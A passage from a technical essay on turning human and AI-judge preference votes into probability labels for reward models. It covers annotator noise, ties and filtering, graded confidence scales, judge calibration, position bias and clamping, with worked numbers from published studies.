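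Careless votes pull the share toward one half. A developer who knew η, the fraction of votes not cast at random, could correct for this by subtracting (1 − η)/2 from the share and dividing the result by η. The correction also divides the standard error by η, which makes it larger. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which corresponds to η = 0.9.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, add a different model in which low effort shrinks the reward gap. The annotator chooses A with probability σ(θ(r(A) − r(B))), where θ is 1 for full effort and 0 for random choice. For η and θ both equal to 0.8, the two models predict these shares:

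| True p | Coin flips on 20% of pairs | Reward gap shrunk by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The two models of annotator error make indistinguishable predictions on contested pairs but different ones on easy pairs. An annotator who flips coins gets some easy pairs wrong, while one who skims still gets nearly all of them right. This matters for training because a vote share of 0.89 corresponds to a reward gap of 2.1, less than half the correct gap of 4.6.

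Carelessness is hardest to detect where the responses are close. If the population is evenly divided, a careful vote and a coin flip have the same distribution, so the vote contains no information about effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels an inspector would need to check to tell an annotator with full effort from one with, say, η = 0.8. On three of the four datasets, even an ideal inspector who knew every pair's true preference probability would need between 100 and 500 labels per annotator. The counts are approximate because they used reward models' calibrated predictions in place of some of those probabilities. Still, a company able to have experts check that many labels could have them label the data instead.

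Their alternative is to show an annotator the same pair twice. An annotator who answers at random repeats the earlier choice half the time. If a careful annotator changes their mind with probability δ/2, the overall chance of agreement is 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, which doesn't depend on how divided other people are. But the agreement rate determines only the product η(1 − δ). The small retest described earlier, in which people repeated 68 percent of their choices, gives a product of 0.36. Under this model, that could mean annotators answered at random on 64 percent of the pairs, or were always careful but had very unstable preferences, or a mix of the two. The method works well only if careful annotators rarely change their minds, and the retest gives some reason to doubt that.

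Golden questions avoid this difficulty by using pairs on which nearly everyone should agree. Liu, Cai and colleagues select the pairs for which a reward model's predictions are most certain. In an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, people who answered every golden question correctly matched the recorded labels more often on other pairs. The difference was larger than with the usual attention checks, which are easy to spot because they tell the annotator which option to select. However, the reward model's predictions may also be highly certain on matters of taste. Excluding everyone whose answers differ from those predictions would then remove people with minority preferences as well as careless annotators, and the vote share would no longer estimate the preference of the original population.

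### Ties and discarded pairs

The Bradley-Terry model has no tie outcome, so a developer has to decide how to count tie votes. Suppose one annotator prefers A and three call the pair a tie. A's share is 1 if the ties are dropped, 0.625 if each counts as half a vote, and 0.25 if they stay in the denominator but count for neither side. Dropping ties estimates the preference among annotators who have one, which hides that most annotators in this example don't. Half votes seem the best choice for training, since they keep the target near one half, which leads to a small reward gap.

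This decision can affect published summaries. Halpern and colleagues exclude ties from MultiPref and report that the majority option received 63 percent of the votes on average. Yet four people flipping coins would produce an average of 69 percent, because whichever side gets more votes counts as the majority. They also list 0.25 as a possible share, but if all four votes were for A or B, the majority share would be at least 0.5. Ties probably remain in the denominator. If so, the 63 percent figure mixes indifference with disagreement and shouldn't be used to estimate how divided people are.

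Many developers then discard pairs on which annotators disagree strongly, although vote shares are meant to capture that disagreement. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out such pairs, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them for their analysis. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), collects three to five graded votes per pair, keeps the three that agree most, and removes the pair if even those three are far apart. The stated reason is that large disagreement suggests an overly subjective task or annotators who missed something important. This filtering may improve a dataset meant to record a single standard of quality, but the remaining votes can no longer be used to estimate a preference probability. If a pair had five votes and each was simply A or B, at least three would agree, so the share among the three kept would always be 0 or 1.

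Keeping only the pairs on which annotators agree unanimously doesn't guarantee that those pairs are uncontroversial either. To test how well models judge descriptions of emotion in videos, *MER 2026* (2026) had three annotators vote on each of 1,000 pairs and kept the 380 on which they reached consensus. If the population had been split 70 to 30 on every pair, with no ties, three independent votes would have been unanimous on about 370 of them. Each of those pairs would have a vote share of 0 or 1 despite the 70 to 30 split, and on about 7 percent of them the annotators would have unanimously chosen the less popular response. The true splits surely varied, but a pass rate of 38 percent is compatible with a good deal of disagreement about the pairs that passed.

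## What does one annotator's stated confidence measure?

Many preference datasets have only one annotator per pair, so there is no vote share to compute. A developer can instead ask that annotator to choose a response and also grade the choice, for example by saying how sure they are or how much better the chosen response is. Grades cost little to collect, but a grade is not yet a probability, and how it relates to other people's preferences depends on the wording of the question.

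### Being sure, finding one much better, and expecting agreement

An annotator comparing the two letters to the landlord might look up the tenancy rule and find that it exists. Either letter would work, but she prefers the short one, A, and is 95 percent sure she would choose it again next week. She thinks A is only slightly better, and she expects just four people in ten to agree with her, because she thinks most people like a friendly letter.

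The annotator's stated confidence of 0.95, used as a soft label, would push the reward gap toward 2.94. Her forecast of agreement, 0.4, would push it toward −0.41, in favour of the letter she rejected. Her preference strength, "slightly better", implies no particular gap until someone assigns it a number. A researcher could check her confidence by asking her again and her forecast by polling other people. Preference strength is not the probability of any event, so it cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated until someone converts it into a probability.

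The Bradley-Terry model connects strength of preference with agreement, because a larger reward gap gives a higher probability of choosing A. But the connection is the same for every prompt only if people's choices are equally noisy on every prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) relaxes this assumption by dividing the reward gap by a noise scale that depends on the prompt. A gap of 3 with a noise scale of 3 then gives the same probability, 0.73, as a gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1. Because the probability depends only on the ratio of gap to noise scale, we can't tell from votes alone whether a preference is strong on a noisy prompt or weak on a clear one.

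### The scales in use

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), annotators compared pairs of summaries and rated how confident they were that one was better than the other on a nine-point scale. Most comparisons went to a single annotator, because the researchers wanted as many labels as possible.

Later datasets mostly record how strongly annotators prefer one response. For *Llama 2* (2023), annotators chose a response and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The lowest grade therefore covers both annotators who see almost no difference and those who cannot judge a difference that may be large.

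Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used three grades in each direction and no tie option. Under their guidelines, "slightly better" is only for differences that are minor or a matter of personal preference, between responses that are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. "Much better" applies when, for example, one answer is correct and the other is not. The grade therefore depends more on how the written standard classifies the difference than on how strongly the annotator feels about it.

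The same guidelines tell annotators to prefer the shorter answer when two responses are otherwise equal. If everyone follows that rule, the shorter response gets a unanimous "slightly better" although nobody had a preference of their own. The low grade then indicates that the vote share of 1 does not reflect a strong preference.

### From a grade to a number

The crudest conversion throws most of the scale away. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the developers of Llama 3 collected four grades, merged the top two, and discarded every comparison with a lower grade. Other developers assign a number to each grade and use it as a soft label, as a margin inside the loss, or as a weight on the loss. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give these typical values:

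| Grade | Assumed soft label | Reward gap at the minimum | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly (or much) better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 3 | 3 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 2 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0 | not used |

Write Δ for the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The Llama 2 developers subtracted a margin m from it:

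L = −ln σ(Δ − m).

When a pair has a margin of 3, training widens a score gap of 3 as strongly as it would widen a gap of zero under an ordinary hard label. *Llama 2* reports that the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses were clearly different.

Wang and colleagues put the number outside the logarithm instead:

L = −m ln σ(Δ).

This has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times in the data. With a margin or a weight, the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap grows, as it does with a hard label. Only the soft label makes training reduce the gap once it is too large.

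Weights also change what a model learns from conflicting choices. Suppose one annotator finds A much better and two find B slightly better, and these choices get weights of 3 and 1. The total loss is −3 ln q − 2 ln(1 − q), where q is the model's probability for A. It is lowest at q = 3/5, although the vote share for A is only 1/3. A model trained with these weights on many similar pairs would favour A because A's supporters feel more strongly. That may be what the developer wants, but q no longer estimates the population preference probability.

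Wang and colleagues tested the losses with a 70-billion-parameter model. The weighted loss scored 92.7 percent on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons, while the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness scores, the weighted loss scored 93.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the ordinary loss 92.7. Sampling error is roughly half a percentage point, so the ranking is plausible but uncertain.

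Afsharrad and colleagues compared the conversions on three base models and two datasets. On RewardBench, soft labels from an assumed table did worse than margins and weights in four of the six comparisons and better than both in the other two. Their own method learns cut points on the reward gap together with the rewards, instead of assuming values. When the gap falls between two neighbouring cut points, the corresponding grade is the most likely one. With cut points symmetric between the two responses, the method had the highest average score in 7 of 12 comparisons on two benchmarks.

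### Fitting grades to other people's votes

A developer who wants the label to be a probability can measure one. This takes some pairs with at least two annotators. For each graded choice, the developer checks whether another annotator, picked at random from those who judged the same pair, chose the same response. The rate of matches becomes the soft label for that grade. The counts in this table are invented:

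| Grade | Choices checked | Matches | Fitted label | Fitted gap | Assumed label | Assumed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 400 | 232 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Better | 400 | 288 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Significantly better | 200 | 176 | 0.88 | 1.99 | 0.95 | 2.94 |

Each fitted label has a standard error of about 0.02, so a thousand checks are enough to show that the assumed labels overstate agreement at every grade. For "slightly better", the assumed gap is more than three times the fitted one. The fitted labels are calibrated against another annotator's vote, whatever the original annotators meant by their grades. They are calibrated only on average, because "slightly better" gets 0.58 both where people split evenly and where two thirds agree.

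### Why finer grades can help

Liu, Pan and colleagues give each grade a value Z between 0 and 1. They instead assume that, for every pair, the average of Z across annotators equals the population preference probability p. Hard labels from randomly drawn annotators satisfy this automatically, but for graded labels it is a substantial assumption about how people use the scale.

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so any two scales that satisfy the assumption have the same expected loss and, with unlimited data, would lead to the same reward model. They differ in how much individual labels scatter around p. Suppose p is 0.7 and each annotator picks either the level just below it, a, or the level just above it, b, with probabilities that make the average label 0.7. The variance of the label is then (p − a)(b − p).

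| Available levels | Levels on either side of 0.7 | Variance of one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.21 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Any value (the "oracle") | 0.7 itself | 0 |

One three-level label would estimate p as precisely as 3.5 hard labels. The general proof relies on converting a graded label Z into a hard label by drawing a 1 with probability Z and a 0 otherwise. This leaves the average unchanged and can only add randomness, so hard labels are never less noisy than unbiased graded ones. Liu, Pan and colleagues express the result through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity tightens a bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, but it does not guarantee a better model.

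The size of the gain depends on whether annotators know anything about other people's preferences. If 70 percent firmly prefer A and answer 1, and 30 percent firmly prefer B and answer 0, the labels are unbiased and their variance is 0.21, exactly as with hard labels. The lower variances in the table require every annotator to answer near 0.7, including those who prefer B. Liu, Pan and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of the population would prefer the response, so that annotators estimate how many people would agree instead of rating how strong the preference is.

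Their experiments did not involve annotators. They took the predictions of a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the true p and drew oracle, five-level, three-level and binary labels from it, so the labels were unbiased by construction. They then trained two small reward models on each kind, five times over. The table gives mean accuracy in percent on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench:

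| Labels | Llama 1B, held-out | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, held-out | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| 5-level | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| 3-level | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Binary | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |

On held-out pairs, the differences were about as small as the variation between runs. On RewardBench, binary labels were clearly worse. Going from two levels to three produced about two thirds of the total gain for Llama and three quarters for Gemma, while going from three to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. If real annotators behaved like these simulated ones, adding a tie option would help more than adding any further grades.

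Real annotators can violate the assumption. If everyone finds A slightly better, p is 1, but if "slightly better" is coded as 0.75, the average label is 0.75. The tie-breaking rule in HelpSteer2-Preference produces this pattern.

Unbiasedness also conflicts with calibration. An unbiased label has the right average for each pair, taken over annotators. A calibrated label has the right average for each label value, taken over pairs, so that p averages 0.7 among the pairs labelled 0.7. Unbiasedness implies E[Zp] = E[p²], and calibration against a fresh vote implies E[Zp] = E[Z²]. Together they give

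E[(Z − p)²] = E[Z²] − 2E[Zp] + E[p²] = 0,

so both can hold only if every label equals p exactly. Annotators would have to know the true split on each pair.

Suppose 80 percent of people prefer one response in every pair, and annotators choose a response without grading their preference. Hard labels for the popular response average 0.8, which matches the share of people who prefer it. But another annotator agrees with a given choice only 68 percent of the time, so the calibrated label for the chosen response is 0.68. With these labels, the average for the popular response is 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.61. A reward model that generalizes across many such pairs would learn a reward gap of 0.44 instead of the correct 1.39. Labels fitted to other people's votes are therefore a good guess about a single pair and help a model that would otherwise memorize individual votes, but they shrink the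 rewards too much for a model that averages over many similar pairs.

### Is people's confidence calibrated?

Psychologists have long found that people answering general-knowledge questions are overconfident on hard ones and often underconfident on easy ones. An annotator judging which response is factually correct could well show the same pattern. The finding applies less to judgments of taste, where there may be no right answer to check confidence against.

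Researchers in other fields have collected graded labels from individuals. For *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), Collins, Bhatt and Weller had 248 people state probabilities for what small images showed. Classifiers trained on these labels performed about as well as classifiers trained on hard labels from many more people, although each label took longer to give. In robotics, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues let people use a slider to show how strongly they preferred one robot trajectory to another, for *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021). In two user studies, robots seemed to learn people's preferences more effectively from the slider than from plain choices. Individuals' grades evidently contain useful information, but they can still be badly calibrated. If everyone's 0.9 really meant 0.7 and everyone's 0.7 meant 0.6, the grades would still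 rank the pairs correctly.

Published work on language-model preferences seems to lack a plot of how often other people agree with an annotator at each level of stated confidence (a reliability curve), so the available evidence is indirect. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved their reward models less than high-confidence labels did, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. In *Llama 2*, the helpfulness reward model's accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell from 80.7 percent for those graded "significantly better" to 67.5, 60.9 and then 54.7 percent for those graded "negligibly better / unsure". The safety reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 94.3 to 55.3 percent. The models therefore predicted annotators' choices more accurately when the grades were higher, but a model's accuracy depends on its own ability as well as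 on how much people agree.

Khorasani and colleagues came closest to measuring agreement itself. In the HelpSteer3 preference data, they set aside one annotator's vote at a time and kept the cases in which at least two annotators remained and all of them had chosen the same response. The withheld vote matched theirs in 96.35 percent of cases when their average preference strength was between 1 and 1.5 on the three-point scale, and in every case when that average was higher. Khorasani and colleagues state that this does not establish calibration.

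The perfect agreement probably results from the filtering described earlier, which removed outlying votes and widely spread pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the limit was a spread of two points. Under that limit, if the two remaining votes average more than 1.5 for A, at least one of them is 2 or 3, so a vote for B would lie three or more points away and the pair would be excluded. The published counts are also consistent with every pair having exactly three votes, since 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split two to one would yield the reported 7,165 withheld votes and the observed rate of disagreement.

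Such filtering greatly increases apparent agreement. In Wang and colleagues' data, a weighted Cohen's kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw grades to 0.878 after they removed outlying votes, pairs with widely spread grades and pairs whose average grade rounded to zero. The removed pairs include those where annotators split two to one and all three rated their preferred response only "slightly better".

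An accurate reliability curve for grades would need unfiltered votes. Most datasets have too few annotators for reliable estimates on single pairs, as Li and colleagues observe, but the curve pools thousands of pairs, so two votes on each are enough. MultiPref and the individual HelpSteer2 annotations would both be suitable.

### When people use the same scale differently

A single curve for all annotators can still be wrong for each of them. Suppose one annotator calls 100 of 200 choices "significantly better", and others agree with 75 percent of those. A second annotator uses the grade for only 20 of 200 choices, and others agree with 95 percent of those. The pooled agreement rate is 94 out of 120, or 0.78. That is nearly right for the first annotator, but for the second it implies a reward gap of 1.29 instead of 2.94.

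Stiennon and colleagues set a separate confidence threshold for each annotator to correct for differences in how boldly annotators state their confidence. They occasionally did the comparisons themselves and found the confidence level above which they expected that annotator's labels to agree with their own 80 percent of the time. When choosing between reward models, they kept only labels above the threshold. This makes "high confidence" comparable between bold and cautious annotators, but it uses the researchers' judgment as the standard. When the researchers checked their agreement with one another on a set of comparisons, they agreed on only 73 percent.

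Subtracting each annotator's average grade and dividing by the typical spread of their grades is simpler and needs no second opinion. It works only if all annotators judge similar pairs, since someone who gets easy pairs has good reason to report strong preferences often. Fitting a separate agreement rate for each annotator and grade avoids that problem but leaves little data for each rate. The second annotator's rate of 0.95, for example, comes from 20 choices and has a standard error of 0.05, so rates within one standard error correspond to reward gaps from about 2.2 to well over 4. A reasonable compromise is to pull each annotator's rate toward the pooled rate, more strongly the fewer choices that annotator has made.

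Learned cut points can correct for a habit that all annotators share. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted training labels by one grade, their reward model's average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85 even with every label altered, compared with 0.84 when trained on the original labels. Correcting for a difference between two annotators would require separate cut points for each person.

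*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) models annotators individually. The method alternates between estimating the true preference on each pair and estimating how often each annotator gives each label when the true preference is A, B or a tie. This can reveal, for instance, that someone calls a tie whenever the choice is hard. But the method assumes that every pair has one true preference, so an annotator who consistently likes short letters when most people like friendly ones would get a low reliability score, as would one who clicks at random.

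## How does an AI judge's output become a preference probability?

An AI judge's label comes from the probabilities it gives to the next token, or piece of text. Those probabilities can change with the developer's choices about how to word the question, which order to show the responses in, and whether to have the judge write out its reasoning first.

### From a multiple-choice question to a label

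*Constitutional AI* produced its harmlessness labels in five steps:

1. A chat model wrote two responses to a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer.
2. The researchers drew one of 16 written principles at random. One principle asks for the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Another warns against responses that are too preachy.
3. A second language model, the judge, received the conversation, the principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". A few worked examples in the same format came first.
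4. The researchers computed the log probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" as the judge's next words.
5. They normalized the two probabilities to add up to 1 and used the result as the soft label.

Normalizing two probabilities is the same as applying the logistic function to the difference between their logarithms:

p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = σ(ln P(A) − ln P(B)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, training therefore converges to a reward gap equal to this difference. In the landlord example, the judge gave the two options 0.42 and 0.18. Their logarithms, −0.868 and −1.715, differ by 0.847, which is the reward gap for a target probability of 0.7. A reward model trained on such labels learns to reproduce the judge's log-odds, regardless of what they measure.

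Normalization also hides the total probability the judge gave to the two options. Probabilities of 0.0042 and 0.0018 give a label of 0.7 too, although more than 99 percent of the judge's probability is on other text. A total that small suggests that the judge did not follow the format, so developers should check the total before using the label.

Since each pair gets only one principle, its label is a probability under that principle alone. Suppose that, for a certain kind of pair, the judge assigns 0.9 under half of the principles and 0.5 under the other half. A reward model that sees many such pairs learns the average, 0.7, because cross-entropy is linear in the target. The researchers report that varying the principle made the reward model notably more robust than using one principle throughout, though they base this on qualitative impressions.

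### Calibration on questions with a right answer

Earlier work on quiz questions led the researchers to expect the labels to be fairly well calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models multiple-choice questions and compared the probability they assigned to each lettered option with how often that option was correct. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included worked examples.

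Calibration depended on the question format. The models saw every option before choosing, and each option's label was a single token. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. On true-or-false questions, the largest model was overconfident when its probabilities were near 0 or 1.

*Constitutional AI* uses the same format, but its questions often lack the kind of correct answer a quiz question has. Its judge also assessed responses from a model in its own series. Kadavath and colleagues found that models had more trouble assessing their own answers than answers written by people. Without worked examples, the probabilities they gave for their own answers were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50 percent. The judge in *Constitutional AI* did get worked examples, which should have helped.

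The researchers also checked calibration directly on 438 comparisons they had written about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each had one response designated as better, and about half were new and deliberately harder. Based on a calibration plot for these questions, they called the judge's probabilities reasonably well calibrated, but they give no expected calibration error (ECE). Even if the plot used all 438 questions, ten equal bins would hold about 44 each, so an observed frequency near 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.07.

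That plot compares the judge's probabilities with the researchers' designation of the better response, rather than with a fresh vote. A judge could be perfectly calibrated on these questions and still give a probability of 0.95 to one response in pairs that divide people 60 to 40. The training pairs may also have been harder to judge, because two responses sampled from the same model can differ very little.

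When the judge answered without writing out its reasoning, soft labels led to much better results than hard labels, though the researchers describe the improvement only qualitatively. They suspect that the labels' calibration is the reason. But hard labels push the reward gap toward infinity, so any target strictly between 0 and 1 might have helped, even one with no information about how close each pair was.

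### Written reasoning and clamping

The researchers also had the judge write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought). For this they used a chat model trained with RLHF to be helpful, because it wrote better reasoning. The judge typically names the better option in its reasoning, then gives that option a probability close to 1.

The judge's overall probability for A is an average over all the reasoning texts t that it might write:

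P(A) = Σ P(t) · P(A given t).

If 70 percent of the texts a judge might write argue for A, and each text determines the verdict, the overall probability of A is 0.7. But a developer who samples only one text gets a label near 1 or near 0, because the uncertainty lies in which text the judge writes. Sampling several texts per pair and averaging the results would recover that uncertainty. The researchers averaged five texts in a test of accuracy, which improved slightly, but doing so for all 182,831 training pairs would have required more than 900,000 texts.

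Clamping the probabilities to between 0.2 and 0.8 improved results slightly, and clamping them to between 0.4 and 0.6 improved results further, so the main results use the narrower range. Without clamping, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

Clamping turns 0.61 and 0.999 into the same label, 0.6. When nearly all the judge's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, nearly all the labels become 0.4 or 0.6. The reward gap at the minimum is then at most 0.41 in either direction, so clamping limits the reward model's confidence, but it does not restore any information about how close a single pair is. A reward model can still average over many similar pairs, as it can with hard labels, but it learns a much smaller gap:

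| Share of reasoning texts that favour A | Gap without clamping | Gap with 0.2 to 0.8 | Gap with 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 1 | no finite value | 1.39 | 0.41 |

These blunt labels worked better, which suggests that limiting confidence is useful in itself. Limiting confidence may also explain part of the advantage of soft labels over hard ones when the judge did not reason first. The researchers could have tested this by replacing those hard labels with 0.4 and 0.6, but they report no such comparison. The same reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and if those kept ordinary hard labels, clamping made harmlessness count for less relative to helpfulness.

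Later measurements confirm that reasoning concentrates a judge's probability on one verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked judges to choose between two responses, either directly or after writing a brief explanation. They measured the standard deviation of the verdict, coding one option as 0 and the other as 1. MT-Bench, like RewardBench, is a set of comparisons with human labels.

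| Judge | Test set | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 0.215 | 0.318 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 0.186 | 0.331 |

For a choice between two options, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A probability of 0.7 gives a standard deviation of 0.46, and a standard deviation of 0.065 corresponds to a probability of 0.996 for the favoured response. GPT-4o was therefore close to certain on most pairs even without reasoning. Because the figures are averages, they could hide a few pairs on which it was much less sure.

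Leaving out the reasoning can make a judge less accurate. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 74.2 to 68.6 percent without it, although GPT-4o's rose from 88.6 to 90.5 percent. Small judges seem unable to compare two responses without the reasoning, so a developer with a small judge may have to choose between more accurate verdicts and more informative probabilities.

### Showing the pair in both orders

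The order of the responses also affects a judge's preference. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained models for summarization and dialogue on AI preferences. They gave judges from Google's PaLM 2 family two candidate responses, numbered 1 and 2, and applied the softmax function to the log probabilities of "1" and "2", the same normalization as in *Constitutional AI*. To offset the effect of order, they repeated this with the responses swapped and averaged each response's two probabilities.

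In a test that showed judges each pair of summaries in both orders, the largest judge favoured the same position both times in 18 percent of pairs, the middle-sized one in 21 percent, and the smallest in 56 percent. In those pairs, the largest judge nearly always favoured the first position, while the other two nearly always favoured the second. A developer therefore can't apply the same correction to every judge.

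Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second. The average is 0.6, but the judge favoured whichever response came first, with a probability of 0.9 and then 0.7. Another judge might give A 0.6 in both orders, which produces the same label. Both probabilities are worth storing because the average alone doesn't distinguish the first judge's position bias from the second judge's mild preference for A.

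Averaging the probabilities doesn't fully remove the bias either. Suppose a judge adds a constant to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. Without any bias, it would give response A 0.88, which is log-odds of 2. If the constant is 4, the judge gives A 0.998 when A comes first and 0.12 when it comes second. The average is 0.56, so a clear preference looks nearly like a tie. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover 0.88 exactly, and it would turn the earlier 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.66. This works only to the extent that position adds a constant, which a developer can test on pairs shown in both orders.

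The procedure in *Constitutional AI* does not include a second pass with the responses in reverse order. If the order was random, position bias favoured neither response overall, but it still made individual labels noisier and pulled their average toward one half.

Combining the two orders before picking a winner also preserves more information than picking a winner in each order. In the example with 0.9 and 0.3, the two separate verdicts cancel out to a tie, whereas the averaged probability of 0.6 favours A. Wang and colleagues measured the effect with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, letting it reason and call ties. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7 percent when they took the most likely verdict in each order and 73.1 percent when they combined the probabilities first.

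Lee and colleagues trained their reward models on the averaged soft labels, but they evaluated the labels only after converting them to hard ones. A label of 0.6 became 1, and they counted how often the hard labels matched a human annotator's choice. Their highest agreement rate for summaries, 78 percent, would be the same if every 0.6 had been 0.99, so it doesn't measure calibration. For summaries, they also kept only the comparisons in which the annotator was highly confident, which removed many of the close comparisons where a soft label should matter most.

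### Judges that have had preference training

In its main experiments without written reasoning, *Constitutional AI* used a pretrained judge, which had learned only to predict text. Many later judges are chat models trained with RLHF, which rewards a model for producing the responses people prefer rather than for matching the frequencies of possible answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF-trained models looked very badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling with a constant of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. Dividing the log-odds by 2.5 turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.9 into 0.71. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no single constant could correct.

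Temperature scaling also cannot correct a judge's position bias, because it leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged and never changes which response the judge favours. It also does little when the judge's probability is already close to 0 or 1 after reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-4o's average standard deviation was 0.002, which corresponds to a probability of 0.999996. Dividing the log-odds by 2.5 lowers that only to 0.993.

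Developers learn the constant from held-out data, usually drawn from the same source as the training set, as *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) explains. The labels in those data determine what the judge is calibrated against, as in Tao and colleagues' experiments, so a constant fitted to quiz questions would not calibrate the judge against people's votes.

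More recent results suggest that changing the temperature may not be enough. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compared temperature changes with extra training by testing how closely models matched target distributions. For Qwen3-8B, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 reduced the average error from 0.322 to 0.252, while extra training reduced it to 0.140 or less at a temperature of 1. The comparison does not show how well either method would work for preference judgments.

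### Asking for a percentage

A developer can also ask the judge to state how likely it is that A is better. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared stated probabilities with the model's own answer frequencies, which they estimated from ten sampled answers per question because many providers did not reveal token probabilities. These are GPT-4's expected calibration errors on three sets of factual questions:

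| Source of the probability | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for several possible answers with a probability for each helped most on the two harder sets. A preference judge could give a probability for each response in the same way. But stated probabilities were not always better than answer frequencies. When Claude 1 gave one guess, its stated probabilities were worse on SciQ (0.265 against 0.216) and slightly worse on TruthfulQA. Every question had a correct answer, so the results don't show whether a stated 70 percent would match a 70 percent vote share.

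Preference training can distort stated confidence too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chat-model project, scored plain wording at 4.03, confident wording at 0.82, and hedged wording at −1.86. A chat model trained on such rewards would learn to avoid hedging. Even at the highest possible sampling temperature, the tested models still used confident expressions more than hedged ones, so a correction that works for token probabilities may leave the wording just as overconfident.

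### What varies when a developer averages

Wang and colleagues also studied judges that score each response separately. Suppose a judge gives A a score of 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and gives B a score of 6 with probability 0.2 and 7 with probability 0.8. If the two scores are independent, A's is higher with probability 0.52 and equal with probability 0.48. Counting ties as half gives A a preference probability of 0.76. Comparing only the most likely scores would give a tie, because both are 7.

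This probability comes from the judge's uncertainty about two scores. Other methods ask the judge several times, change something between the questions, and average the results. The average then reflects whatever the developer changed:

| What changes between answers | What disagreement among the answers reflects |
|---|---|
| The order of the responses | Position bias |
| The sampled reasoning | How often the judge's own arguments lead to each verdict |
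| The principle | How much the choice depends on which part of the standard applies |
| The persona the judge adopts | Differences between the people the model imitates |

In the landlord example, the AI judge might choose the short letter under a principle that rewards accuracy and the long one under a principle that rewards friendliness. If it chooses the short letter under seven of ten principles, the average could be 0.7 even though each choice is clear. That average would match the share of people who prefer the short letter only if people happened to hold the principles in those proportions.

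Only personas directly imitate a sample of people. The average of their answers estimates a population preference probability if the developer draws the personas in the right proportions and the model accurately predicts each kind of person's choice. Asking the same model more often reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a stereotype the model applies to every persona.

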